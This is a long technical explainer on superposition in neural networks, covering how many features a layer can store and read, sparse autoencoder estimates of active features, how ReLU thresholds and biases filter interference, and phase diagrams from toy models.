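A certificate based on restricted isometry can cover more active features than one based on pairwise overlaps, because restricted isometry concerns whole combinations of directions. Shi and colleagues note that when m is much larger than d, a pairwise certificate works only up to about √d active features (about 64 in the running example), because no arrangement can push the largest overlap much below 1/√d.

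| Decoder | Guarantee | Width | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear reader per feature | All m readings within ε for a given active set, except with probability δ | (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ) is enough | Random directions, independent of which features are active; values of size at most 1 |
| One linear reader per feature | All m readings within ε for every set of up to k active features | Order k² log m is enough; order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary | Best possible directions and readers; values of size at most 1; k small compared with m for the lower bound |
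| Linear reader with a bias and an increasing activation function | Present and absent features separated for every set of up to k | Order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary | Features are 0 or 1; k small compared with m |
| Basis pursuit | Exact values for every set of up to k active features | Order k log(m/k) is enough | Known directions with restricted isometry; no other activity in the layer |

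The three rates are compatible because they apply under different conditions. A width of order k log m is enough for linear readers if they may fail on rare active sets. A width of order k log(m/k) is enough for basis pursuit on every active set because it can use the whole vector to decide about each feature. The required width rises to nearly k² when the readers must be linear and no active set may fail. In all three cases, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width if k stays fixed, so the rates differ only in how many features can be active at once.

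A single layer can't run basis pursuit, which takes many steps, but a network might approximate it over several layers. Vompa points to a proof that transformers can implement iterative algorithms of this kind. If trained models do this, they could use features that a standard sparse autoencoder can't recover, because it takes only one linear reading per feature.

His experiments with iterative decoders gave mixed results, however. He added rounds of correction to a sparse autoencoder, where each round reads the remaining error along every feature direction, adjusts all the coefficients and keeps the 32 largest. On the image model CLIP, replacing the activations with the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.056 with no correction and by 0.023 after eight rounds. On Qwen3-4B, where removing the strongest feature first had helped, the same replacement raised the loss by 0.100 with no correction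 and by 0.132 after sixteen rounds.

### How many features are active in a language model

The widths above depend mainly on k, which is usually estimated with sparse autoencoders. In the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues, the average number of active features was at most 300, and the largest autoencoder had 34 million features. With those two values, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula for a typical active set gives a width of about 54,000. The construction that covers every active set gives about 28 million.

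Residual streams have at most tens of thousands of dimensions, so if these counts are roughly right, language models are far too narrow for the known construction that works for every set of active features. The worst-case failures that Borobia and colleagues found at 13 to 45 active features are consistent with this. Such models must depend on the sets that cause failures being rare in ordinary text.

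It is less clear whether current models are wide enough for typical sets. Having no errors on 99% of inputs requires a width of 54,000, which is at or above the upper end of current models. If 10 false positives per input are tolerable, the normal approximation gives about 30,000. A layer also doesn't read all the stored features. Garg and colleagues note that it applies only as many linear readers as it has neurons. In the running example, a block of 16,384 neurons that each read one feature would have about 11 false positives per input, compared with 690 for a million readers. The width needed to avoid errors altogether falls much less, from 15,300 to 12,000, because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of readers.

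Unequal feature values matter here, as they did for the typical noise, because the k in the tail bound is really the sum of the squared feature values. The number of active features alone therefore doesn't determine which features a model reads reliably.

The counts are uncertain because the person training a sparse autoencoder largely decides them. Some designs fix the number of active features, which Vompa set to 32 for Qwen3-4B, and others control it through a penalty on activity. Templeton and colleagues used a penalty, and their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the autoencoders may have missed some features.

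Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that choosing the autoencoder that reconstructs activations best for its sparsity can give the wrong number of active features. They generated data from 50 known features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average, and trained autoencoders that allowed 5, 11 or 18 active features. With a limit of 11, the autoencoder learned the true directions. With a limit of 5, every learned direction mixed features whose activity was correlated, yet the mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions under the same limit. The true directions were perpendicular, so the mixing came from the correlations and not from interference.

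They propose instead choosing the number of active features, k, by the average size of the overlap between learned directions, which was lowest at the true k in their synthetic data. On Gemma 2 2B, the k chosen this way matched the one at which small groups of learned features best identified known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used sparse autoencoders allow too few active features. If the true k is twice a published count, the width needed for a typical active set doubles, and the width needed by the construction that works for every active set quadruples.

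## How a threshold and a bias remove the noise

In the running example, each tied reader picks up noise with a standard deviation σ = √(k/d) = 0.156. There are a million readers, so if every feature has importance 1, their squared errors add up to about 24,400 per input. A network that stored nothing and always output 0 would have an error of 100, which is 1 for each active feature. The best linear readers shrink every output almost to zero and have an error of 99.6. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the tied readers reduces their error to about 29.

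### What gets through a ReLU

The reading of an absent feature is pure noise, N, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. A ReLU without a bias turns the negative readings into 0, which halves the mean squared error on absent features.

It does much better than that when the overlaps are negative. Shi and colleagues work through a case with two on/off features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension, so that h = x₁ − x₂. One reader outputs ReLU(h) and the other ReLU(−h). Both are right unless the two features are active together, when h is 0 and both read as absent. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the R² of each reader is 1 − p/(1−p), or 0.9999 at p = 0.0001. The best linear reader has an R² of only 0.5 no matter how rare the features are, because half of the variance of h comes from the other feature. A low score from a linear probe,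 a simple classifier trained to find a feature in activations, is therefore weak evidence that the feature is missing.

With many features in random directions, about half of the overlaps are positive, and a plain ReLU does not remove the positive noise. A bias of −θ removes most of this noise, but it also lowers the reading of every present feature by θ, as in the plane example.

The leakage is the mean squared output of a reader whose feature is absent. For normally distributed noise, it depends only on σ and on t = θ/σ, the threshold in standard deviations. Let φ(t) be the standard normal density and Q(t) the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

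1. Write the noise as N = σz. The output is σ(z − t) if z is greater than t, and 0 otherwise. The leakage is therefore σ² times the integral of (z − t)²φ(z) from t to infinity.
2. Expand the square into z² − 2tz + t². Over the same range, the integral of z²φ(z) is tφ(t) + Q(t), the integral of zφ(z) is φ(t), and the integral of φ(z) is Q(t).
3. Adding the three parts gives

leakage = σ² [(1 + t²) Q(t) − t φ(t)]

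The bracket is the fraction of the noise's mean square that gets through. It is 0.5 at t = 0 (zero bias), 0.075 at t = 1, 0.0058 at t = 2 and 0.0002 at t = 3. Each standard deviation added to t removes a larger share of what was left.

### Where to set the threshold

An active feature outputs 1 − θ + N, so its squared error is θ² + σ² on average. The total error on an input is the leakage of the 999,900 absent features plus this error on the 100 active ones:

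| t | θ | Fraction let through | Error on absent features | Error on active features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no ReLU | – | 1 | 24,412 | 2.4 | 24,414 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 12,206 | 2.4 | 12,208 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.075 | 1,839 | 4.9 | 1,844 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.0058 | 141 | 12 | 153 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.0002 | 5.0 | 24 | 29 |
| 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.00003 | 0.7 | 32 | 33 |

The total is lowest at t = 3.06. Raising the threshold slightly reduces every output by the same small amount, which improves the outputs of absent features and worsens those of active ones. The two effects cancel at the best threshold, where the outputs of all the absent features add up to kθ, the total amount that the bias subtracts from the active features. In the running example both sums are about 48.

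For a single feature, the same condition is

[φ(t) − t Q(t)] / t = p / (1 − p)

The left side falls as t rises, so rarer features need higher thresholds. A feature that is almost always absent can leak on many more inputs than it can be shrunk on. At the same noise level, the best t is 1.7 for a feature active on one input in 100, 2.4 for one in 1,000, 3.1 for one in 10,000 and 4.1 for one in a million. For the one-in-a-million feature, θ is 0.64, so it outputs only 0.36 when it appears. A feature's importance does not affect the best threshold, because it multiplies both kinds of error.

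A threshold works only if the signal is well above the noise. At a width of 768 with 100 active features, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.36, and three standard deviations exceed the reading of a present feature. The best threshold is then about 1.3, and it gives an error of about 96, hardly better than always outputting 0.

The number of active features also varies between inputs. This variation didn't affect the average noise without a threshold, but it raises the average leakage with one, because leakage grows much faster than σ². If k has a standard deviation of 10, as it does for independent features, the average leakage at θ = 0.47 rises from 5.0 to 5.8. If the threshold is set for typical inputs, an input with twice as many active features (200) has a leakage of 196 and a total error of 250, which is worse than the error of 200 from always outputting 0. Features with a few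 very large values, like those Vompa found in Qwen3-4B, could cause the same problem, since one strong feature can raise the noise as much as many ordinary ones.

### Restoring the gain

Most of the remaining error comes from shrinking the active features. The network can undo this by multiplying the output by 1/(1 − θ), so that a feature with value 1 again gives an output of 1 on average. The multiplication also enlarges the noise. At t = 3 the leakage becomes 3.5 times as large, so the total error falls only from 29 to 26.

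But once shrinking no longer adds error, the threshold can be higher. At t = 3.6, where θ is 0.56 and the gain is 2.3, the total error is about 15. Most of that is now noise on the active features, which the gain amplifies from a standard deviation of 0.156 to 0.36.

A network with a tied readout can restore the gain by making its directions longer. If every direction is 1.5 times as long, every reading is 2.3 times as large, and the bias has to be −1.29 to cut off readings at the same relative point. Large weights therefore occur with large negative biases.

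Small networks learn this solution during training. Elhage and colleagues stored five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature active on 5% of inputs. The feature vectors formed a regular pentagon, in which neighbouring features overlap by 0.31 and non-neighbouring features by −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative interference, at least on inputs with one active feature. The trained networks had a slightly negative bias that reduced the positive interference, and their feature vectors were longer than 1 to compensate for the bias. Elhage and colleagues interpreted the extra length mainly as a sign of how much positive interference a feature receives.

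When features are very sparse, most inputs contain no active features. The output on those inputs is ReLU(b), so any positive bias adds error.

A higher gain corrects only one feature value exactly. With θ = 0.56 and a gain of 2.3, a feature of value 1 outputs 1, but a feature of value 0.6 outputs 0.09, and any value below 0.56 outputs 0. The toy features take values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which probably explains why the trained biases are only slightly negative.

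### Steeper filters for on/off features

A single ReLU does nothing about the noise on active features. In the running example, this noise adds only 2.4 to the error at a gain of 1, but it dominates once the gain is restored. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of interference in an appendix to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. In alternating interference, one of two overlapping features is present and a reader has to avoid reporting the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present. A threshold handles alternating interference well because it only has to separate high readings from low ones. Simultaneous interference is harder because the reader must give the same output for medium and high readings, and a different one for low readings. A ReLU can't do this, since its output keeps rising with the reading.

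If the feature is always either 0 or 1, two ReLUs can do it. For a reading r and two cut-off points a < b, the function

[ReLU(r − a) − ReLU(r − b)] / (b − a)

is 0 below a, rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between a and b, and stays at 1 above b. It removes small noise on absent features, as a biased ReLU does, and it also removes noise on present features, because a present feature that reads 0.9 and one that reads 1.2 both output exactly 1.

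Bayes' rule shows where to put the cut-offs. The output with the smallest mean squared error is the probability that the feature is present, given its reading. For normal noise, that probability is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) exp(−(r − ½)/σ²))

This is an S-shaped curve. In the running example it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between r = 0.67 and r = 0.78, passing through ½ at r = 0.72. It is centred well above 0.5 because the feature is nearly always absent, so a reading of 0.5 is far more likely to be noise. A clipped step that rises between r = 0.65 and r = 0.8 is close to this curve and gives a total error of about 4.5, of which 1.5 comes from absent features and 3 from active ones. A sudden jump from 0 to 1 at r = 0.72 gives about 5.6, so most of the benefit comes from the flat parts of the curve.

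| Filter in the running example | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Tied linear readers | 24,414 |
| Always output 0 | 100 |
| Best linear readers | 99.6 |
| Biased ReLU, gain of 1 | 29 |
| Biased ReLU, gain restored | 15 |
| Two ReLUs forming a clipped step | 4.5 |

The clipped step loses information about a feature's strength, since a value of 0.5 becomes 0 and a value of 2 becomes 1. It also needs two neurons per feature, so a block of 16,384 neurons could clean only 8,192 of the million features, which is a serious limitation if the network has to repeat the cleaning after every layer. And when the noise is comparable to the signal, sharpening the filter can't help. At a width of 768, the Bayes curve passes through ½ at a reading of 1.7, and a feature that reads exactly 1 is still absent more than 99% of the time.

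Gurnee and colleagues argue that interference is much worse for features with continuous values than for on/off features, because a small true value looks the same as a large interfering one. They compare toy experiments by Elhage and colleagues, in which networks tended to fit no more than five continuous features into two dimensions, with later work in which networks fitted many more on/off features with little loss of performance. But the on/off features were also mutually exclusive, so simultaneous interference could not occur, and this may explain some of the difference.

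### Why the worst case does not improve

A threshold reduces the error in the running example by a factor of more than 800. But Garg and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a bias and a ReLU barely reduce the width a layer needs.

The results are compatible because the theorems concern the order of the readings on the worst set of active features, while the loss averages the squared error over typical inputs. Without a threshold, nearly all of that error comes from the 999,900 absent features, each of which contributes a little. A threshold removes these small errors, but it cannot change the order of any two readings that exceed it.

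At a threshold of 0.5, about 690 absent features still have readings above it on each input. If the readers reported each one as fully present, they would add 690 to the squared error. A biased ReLU outputs only the excess over the threshold, which averages 0.04, so all 690 together add about 2.3. These features still count as misread in the theorems' sense, but most of the errors are too small to affect the loss much.

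The low loss is an average, and some inputs still produce large errors. On the worst possible set of 100 features, the readout for an absent feature is 6.2, and with θ = 0.47 the output is still 5.7. A clipped step would limit the output to 1, but the feature would still appear to be present. Filtering makes a layer accurate on average because sets like these almost never occur, so whether it works in a real model depends on which features occur together as well as on the bias.

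### Negative biases in trained language models

If language models remove interference with thresholds, their neurons should have negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this pattern in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their evidence is early, and the models are small by current standards.

Their prediction comes from a construction in which exactly one of n on/off features is active at a time, and the network stores them as n evenly spaced vectors of equal length in a plane. Nearest neighbours then have a cosine similarity of cos(2π/n). A tied ReLU readout recovers every feature exactly if the vectors have squared length 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)) and the bias is −cos(2π/n)/(1 − cos(2π/n)). With 5 features, the length is 1.2 and the bias is −0.45. With 20, the length is 4.5 and the bias is −19.4. Any number of features fits into two dimensions this way, but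 more features require larger weights and more negative biases.

The researchers multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector and compared the layers of all seven models. The early layers stood out for their large weights and large negative biases. The researchers concluded that roughly the first quarter of the layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

Other evidence in the paper supports this. Many neurons in early layers responded to two-word phrases such as "social security", but also to many unrelated phrases. None of these neurons reliably identified "social security" alone. Adding the activations of three of them separated the phrase almost perfectly from all other observed token combinations, because the three neurons shared that phrase but responded to different sets of other phrases. Adding activations in this way filters interference without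 depending on any one neuron's threshold.

The weight pattern itself is weaker evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that factors other than superposition could explain it. Their construction has one neuron for each feature, so it describes how neurons read features superposed in the residual stream. It doesn't directly describe neurons that share features among themselves. The real neurons also use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that doesn't cut off sharply at 0. All seven models had the same design and training data.

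A neuron may also need a negative bias for reasons unrelated to noise. The appendix describes how a neuron could detect that features x and y are both present by computing ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 if both have value 1 and 0 if only one does. The neuron needs the bias of −1 even if the two features have perpendicular directions and there is no interference. Recognising that "social" and "security" occur together is this kind of task, and Gurnee and colleagues believe that combining words into phrases is one of the main functions of early layers. Early layers might therefore have more negative biases because they combine more words.

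*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found the same pattern in neurons that respond to the same inputs across copies of a model trained from different random starting weights. Compared with other neurons in the same layer, these neurons typically had large weights and large negative biases. They were active less often, and their inputs were usually negative with occasional very large positive values, as one would expect from a neuron that responds to a single feature. The weights and biases that Gurnee and colleagues took as a sign of neurons sharing many features thus also appear in neurons that seem to have only one. Together, the two studies show that a negative bias alone can't identify superposition among neurons. They don't directly contradict each other, because the earlier study compares layers and the later one compares neurons within a layer.

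Toy experiments suggest the relation could even be the reverse. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), neurons that responded to a single feature had negative biases, while those that responded to several had positive ones. When biases were negative on average at the start of training and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) was used, most neurons ended up with one feature each. This makes sense if the bias works as a filter, since a neuron with a high threshold ignores every feature except the one that drives it most strongly.

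All of these findings fit the idea that neurons with negative biases do not respond to weak inputs, but they don't show whether those inputs are interference from other features, partial evidence for a phrase, or something else. A more direct test would measure the interference reaching each neuron and compare it with the neuron's threshold. If thresholds serve mainly to remove interference, they should be higher where interference is larger, and neurons that read rarer features should have higher thresholds for the same amount of interference.

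Measuring bias parameters can also miss thresholds. Some language models have no bias parameters in their blocks of neurons, but *JoMA* (2023), a mathematical analysis of how transformers train, finds that the weights of such a neuron can still contain an implicit bias. Part of the weight vector lines up with the embedding of the current token, so that token adds a fixed amount to the neuron's input whenever it appears. If the amount is negative, the neuron becomes active only when the surrounding tokens match its pattern well enough to outweigh it. The neuron can therefore have a different threshold for each token.

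## When storing one more feature lowers the loss

With linear readers, storing more features than the layer has dimensions never lowers the loss, so any gain from superposition comes from the nonlinearity.

### Why linear readers gain nothing

Consider the toy model without its ReLU, on features that are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variance. The directions wᵢ can have any length. Elhage and colleagues, adapting earlier work by Saxe and colleagues on how linear networks learn, write the loss as two sums:

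L ∝ Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wⱼ · wᵢ)²

The first sum, over the features, is the "feature benefit" term. It falls as the length of each feature's direction approaches 1. The second sum, over all ordered pairs of different features, is the interference. It measures the error that feature i causes in the reading of feature j, weighted by the importance of j.

When a network has one dimension for two equally important features, storing both gives no lower loss than storing one perfectly. If the features' directions are the numbers a and b, the loss is (1 − a²)² + (1 − b²)² + 2a²b², which simplifies to 1 + (1 − a² − b²)². The lowest possible loss is 1, and the network reaches it whenever a² + b² = 1. It can store one feature perfectly and drop the other, or store both at a² = b² = ½. Storing both lowers the benefit term from 1 to ½ but raises the interference term from 0 to ½, so the total stays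 the same.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives a short proof, for any number of features, that the loss is at least m − d when all features are equally important. The loss equals m minus the sum of 2λ − λ² over the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW. Each term is at most 1, because 2λ − λ² = 1 − (1 − λ)², and at most d eigenvalues are non-zero, so the sum is at most d. Keeping d features along perpendicular directions and dropping the others achieves this minimum loss.

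Using separate directions for reading and storing features doesn't help. Shi and colleagues point out that the matrix of inner products between the reading and storing directions still has rank at most d, and the best rank-d approximation to perfect reading leaves an error of m − d units, where a unit is the variance of one feature. In the running example, 995,904 units of about 0.0001 each give the error of 99.6 stated earlier for the best linear readers. If importances differ, the same argument gives a minimum loss equal to the sum of the m − d smallest importances, so the best linear network keeps the d most important features, as the linear models trained by Elhage and colleagues did.

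The proof assumes that the loss counts errors on absent features, which is where nearly all linear interference occurs. The forum post *alternative models of superposition* describes a toy model whose loss counts only the active features, and reports that dozens of features then fit into two dimensions. The formula suggests the same result, because overlap adds no loss when one feature is active and the loss ignores all the other outputs. The post is based on about 30 hours of work and presents its findings as uncertain. A language model's loss is probably between the two cases, because a false reading matters only if a later layer uses it.

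### What the ReLU changes

To see the effect of a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of features active on an input:

L = Sᵐ L₀ + p Sᵐ⁻¹ L₁ + p² Sᵐ⁻² L₂ + … + pᵐ Lₘ

Here S is 1 − p, and Lₖ is the loss added up over all sets of exactly k active features. L₀ only penalises positive biases. If active features have value 1, the next term is

L₁ = Σ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

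The two sums have the same form as in the linear case, the first over features and the second over ordered pairs, except that a negative overlap now contributes nothing to the second sum.

Negative interference therefore adds no loss when exactly one feature is active. A d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d non-zero vectors with no positive overlap between any two of them, and d perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors reach this maximum. So a ReLU without a bias can reduce L₁ to zero for twice as many features as dimensions.

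With more features than that, some overlaps must be positive. If all directions have length 1 and the biases are zero, minimising L₁ means spreading points over a sphere to make the sum of their squared positive overlaps as small as possible. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem in chemistry, which is to find how electrons confined to a sphere would arrange themselves. With a negative bias, small positive overlaps add no loss either, and Gurnee and colleagues' construction, which places n on/off features around a circle, reduces the one-active error to zero for any n.

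The number of features worth storing therefore depends on L₂ and the later terms, where active features interfere with one another and several small overlaps can together pass a threshold. Elhage and colleagues concentrate on L₁ because it dominates as S approaches 1, but this requires pm to be small, not just p. In the running example, pm is 100, and the probability that an input has fewer than two active features is about 10⁻⁴¹. The toy networks partly avoid this problem by arranging features into small, mutually perpendicular groups, so that only features in the same group interfere.

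Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner bound how much a nonlinear reader can gain. In their model, each reader raises its reading to an odd power q. This filters noise much as a threshold does, since cubing leaves 1 unchanged but turns 0.1 into 0.001. The features are equally important and have values symmetric around zero, and the model has no biases.

The gain is the reduction in squared error compared with always outputting 0. With linear readers or perpendicular directions, it is of order pd. With readers of power q and at least dᵠ features, it is of order pdᵠ once p is below about 1/dᵠ. A layer with d = 10 and cubic readers then gains about as much as if it stored 1,000 features instead of 10, up to constants the theorem does not specify. At p = 1/dᵠ, an average of one of dᵠ stored features is active, so the full gain appears only when features are rarely active together.

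When p is larger than this, the upper and lower bounds differ. If the values have a well-behaved distribution, such as the normal, the gain never exceeds order d, however many features the network stores. The researchers' numerical tests, with 6,000 features and widths of 10 and 15, matched the prediction for small p and were ambiguous for larger p.

### Two features in one dimension

Let two independent on/off features share a layer with a single dimension, and let each be active with probability p. The network has two sensible choices if I₂ is no larger than I₁:

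- Keep feature 1 and drop feature 2. The output for feature 2 is always 0, which is wrong by 1 whenever it is active, so the expected loss is I₂p.
- Store them in opposite directions, as in the earlier example with h = x₁ − x₂. Both readings are wrong when both features are active and correct otherwise, so the expected loss is (I₁ + I₂)p².

Sharing has the lower loss when

p < I₂ / (I₁ + I₂)

If the two features are equally important, the limit is ½. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the limit is 1/11, because a collision destroys the readings of both features, including the more important one. If feature 2 is more important, the network would drop feature 1 instead, and the two importances swap places in the formula.

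Shi and colleagues note that the comparison changes if the network outputs a dropped feature's average instead of 0. The limit then becomes I₂/(I₁ + 2I₂), which is 1/3 for equal importance. The difference disappears as features become rare.

If the features have different activation probabilities, dropping feature 2 gives a loss of I₂p₂ and sharing gives a loss of (I₁ + I₂)p₁p₂. The factor p₂ cancels, so sharing gives a lower loss than dropping feature 2 when p₁ < I₂/(I₁ + I₂). In this example, the better choice depends on how often feature 1 is active, not on how rare feature 2 is.

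For features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the toy model, a collision adds less error. If the two features are active at 0.9 and 0.3, the stronger one reads 0.6 and the weaker reads 0, so each reading is off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The average squared error per feature in a collision is then 1/6, compared with 1/3 for a dropped feature that is active. If a dropped feature outputs 0, sharing gives a lower loss when p < 2I₂/(I₁ + I₂), which is any p below 1 when the importances are equal. If the network instead outputs the dropped feature's average, sharing with equal importances gives a lower loss only when p < 4/7.

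### Phase diagrams from trained networks

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension to see which solution training finds. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the activation probability of both from 1 to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting diagram has three regions. In one the network drops the second feature, in another it stores the second feature in the opposite direction to the first, and in the third it gives the second feature the whole dimension.

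The boundaries were sharp, and they also appeared in a diagram that the researchers calculated from the losses of the three solutions. Sharp boundaries are expected if training reaches the solution with the lowest loss. Each solution's loss changes smoothly with p and I₂, but the network switches solutions where their loss curves cross. At the crossing, the lowest achievable loss is continuous but its slope changes abruptly, which physicists call a first-order phase change.

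Toy Models of Superposition repeats the experiment with three features in two dimensions, varying the importance I of the third. Its calculated diagram compares four solutions. For on/off features that are each active with probability p, the loss is Ip if the model drops the third feature, p if it drops one of the others, (1 + I)p² if it pairs the third with one of the others, and 2p² if it pairs the first two with each other. When p is small enough that sharing a dimension gives a lower loss than dropping a feature, the third feature shares a dimension if I is below 1 and gets its own if I is above 1, leaving the first two to share.

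"Toy Models of Superposition" leaves out a fifth solution, in which all three features are 120° apart. With unit directions, no bias and equal importance, its loss is 1.5p² + 1.5p³, which is lower than 2p² when p is below 1/3. More features allow more such arrangements. In another experiment, with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important when all features were always active. At 80% sparsity it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

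In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the loss exactly for two features in one dimension, without biases. This gave the loss as a function of two weights, so he could map all of its minima without relying on training. Most resembled the three simple solutions, though the weights could differ somewhat in size. Some minima moved smoothly as sparsity changed, which explains a blurry patch in the diagram near the point where the three regions meet.

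McGrath also found a fourth regime, which he called the "confused feature" regime. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are both about 1/√2, so the features point in the same direction and each output is the average of the two values. For two equally important features with uniform values, the loss of this solution is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the loss from storing them in opposite directions when p is above about 0.58. This seems to depend on the missing bias, since a network with a bias can get the same loss by storing one feature and outputting the other's average.

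For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the loss has two minima, and training may reach the lower one from a smaller range of starting weights. A phase diagram made by training may therefore show the solutions gradient descent usually reaches rather than those with the lowest loss.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how short training runs can also mislead. The experiments used a width of 20 with 20, 40, 80 or 160 features, and three networks for each setting. After 1,500 steps, some networks with 20 features seemed to use superposition even though there were enough dimensions for every feature. After 8,000 steps, each of the 20 features had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero at every sparsity. A rare feature appears in few training batches, so the network learns it slowly.

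Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) also reproduced the sharp transitions in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. They trained networks with two features in one dimension, three in one and three in two, kept the best of ten networks at each setting, and found clear phase changes in all three cases. When they split the network into sub-networks, called experts, and sent each input to only one, the transitions became gradual and the experts used less superposition. However, they kept the width of the active expert fixed, so a network with two experts had twice as many dimensions overall, which may account for part of the difference.

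The diagrams also depend on the activation function. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, commented that the group had replicated the plots by Elhage and colleagues but found that the diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. The general pattern, that rare features tend to share dimensions and unimportant ones tend to be dropped, has more support than the exact position of any boundary.

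### A rule for many random directions

In a layer with thousands of dimensions, an extra feature adds a little noise to every reader rather than colliding with one partner. The following rule, a rough calculation and not a published theorem, estimates when adding a feature is worthwhile. It assumes on/off features of equal importance and equal activation probability p, random unit directions, normally distributed noise and biased ReLU readers with a gain of 1. As before, σ² is k/d, θ is the threshold, t is θ/σ and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

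1. Leaving the new feature out costs about p, because an output of 0 is wrong by 1 whenever the feature is active.
2. Storing it replaces that cost with two smaller ones. When the feature is active, its error is θ² + σ² on average, and when it is absent its reader leaks. The saving is p(1 − θ² − σ²) minus the leakage.
3. The new feature is active with probability p and its squared overlap with any other direction averages 1/d. It therefore raises the noise variance of every other reader by p/d.
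4. This extra noise affects an absent feature only when its reading is above the threshold, which has probability Q(t). The leakage of each absent feature thus rises by (p/d)Q(t). The readings of active features are nearly always above the threshold, so their error rises by the full p/d.
5. With about m absent features and k active ones, the total harm is (p/d)(mQ(t) + k).

Dividing the saving and the harm by p gives the condition under which another feature lowers the loss:

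1 − θ² − σ² − leakage/p > (mQ(t) + k)/d

In the running example at t = 3, θ² is 0.220, σ² is 0.024 and the leakage divided by p is 0.050, so the left side is 0.71. On the right side, multiplying a million readers by Q(3) = 0.00135 gives 1,350, and adding the 100 active features and dividing by 4,096 gives 0.35. Feature number 1,000,001 is worth storing because it removes about twice as much error as it adds. If the gain is restored at t = 3.6, the margin is wider, with 0.85 on the left side and 0.33 on the right.

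The same reasoning shows that linear readers, which have no threshold, can store few features. A tied linear reader has a squared error of σ² whether or not its feature is present, and σ²/p is m/d. The left side of the condition becomes 1 − m/d and the right side becomes m/d, so storing another feature lowers the loss only while m is below d/2. The running example has 244 features per dimension, so m is far above that limit. A ReLU with no bias raises the limit to about d.

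Both limits are half of what careful arrangement achieves, since perpendicular directions can hold d features with linear readers and opposite pairs can hold 2d with a ReLU. Random directions are a poor choice when there are few features per dimension. But with a million features, storing them all in random directions with a good threshold gives a total error of about 29, compared with about 99 for storing 8,192 in opposite pairs and leaving out the rest.

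At the best threshold, the two sides of the rule always add up to 1, so another feature lowers the loss as long as the right side is below ½. At t = 3.06, the sides are 0.71 and 0.29. The right side also equals the total error of the stored features divided by k, so the network should keep adding features until their total error is half of what it would be if every output were 0. The factor of a half arises because the noise in each reading and the number of readings both grow in proportion to m. The total error therefore grows as m², and one more feature adds twice the average error per feature.

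Solving for the break-even point gives the number of equally rare features that a layer of width 4,096 should store, provided that the data contain that many:

| Activation probability p | Best t | Dimensions needed per active feature | Features worth storing at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.7 | 10 | 39,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 17 | 243,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.1 | 24 | 1.7 million |
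| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.1 | 39 | 104 million |

Each hundredfold reduction in p adds about 14 or 15 dimensions per active feature, so storing every feature becomes worthwhile at a width of roughly 2.3 to 2.9 times k ln(1/p). For a million features with 100 active, that width is about 2,400. Elhage and colleagues derive a bound of the same form from compressed sensing. If k is p times m, the number of features a toy model can store is proportional to its width, and the ratio of features to width increases as features become rarer.

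At the break-even point the readings are quite inaccurate. With 1.7 million features and 171 of them active, σ is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.63, so the reading for an active feature is only about 0.37 instead of 1. The rule gives the number of features that minimises total squared error, so a network that needs accurate values should store fewer.

### Dropping features in trained networks

The closest published counterpart to this rule is in Guo, Liu and Gore's *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026). They trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, 50 of them active on average, and varied the width. Active features had values spread evenly between 0 and 2.

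In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though they all had the same statistics. One group had vectors of ordinary length and the other had vectors of almost zero length, with few in between. As the width increased, more features joined the first group, until at a critical width the network stored all 10,000. Even the narrowest networks stored more features than they had dimensions, so a network can be in superposition and still drop most of its features.

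Their calculation gives r features directions of equal length and drops the rest. It assumes normally distributed noise, with a variance set by the number of active stored features, their mean squared value and the lower bound on the mean squared overlap between directions. For each r, they chose the length and bias that minimise the error, added the error on the dropped features, and found the r with the lowest total loss. The predicted number of stored features and loss agreed well with the trained networks, though the trained networks did slightly better than predicted when all features were stored.

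The critical width grows as k log(m/k), the same form as in the simpler rule. The loss also behaves differently on either side of it. Far below the critical width, most of the error comes from dropped features, so the total loss is about k times the mean squared value of an active feature and hardly depends on the width. Far above it, the total loss on an input is about

2σᵥ² (k²/d) ln(m/k)

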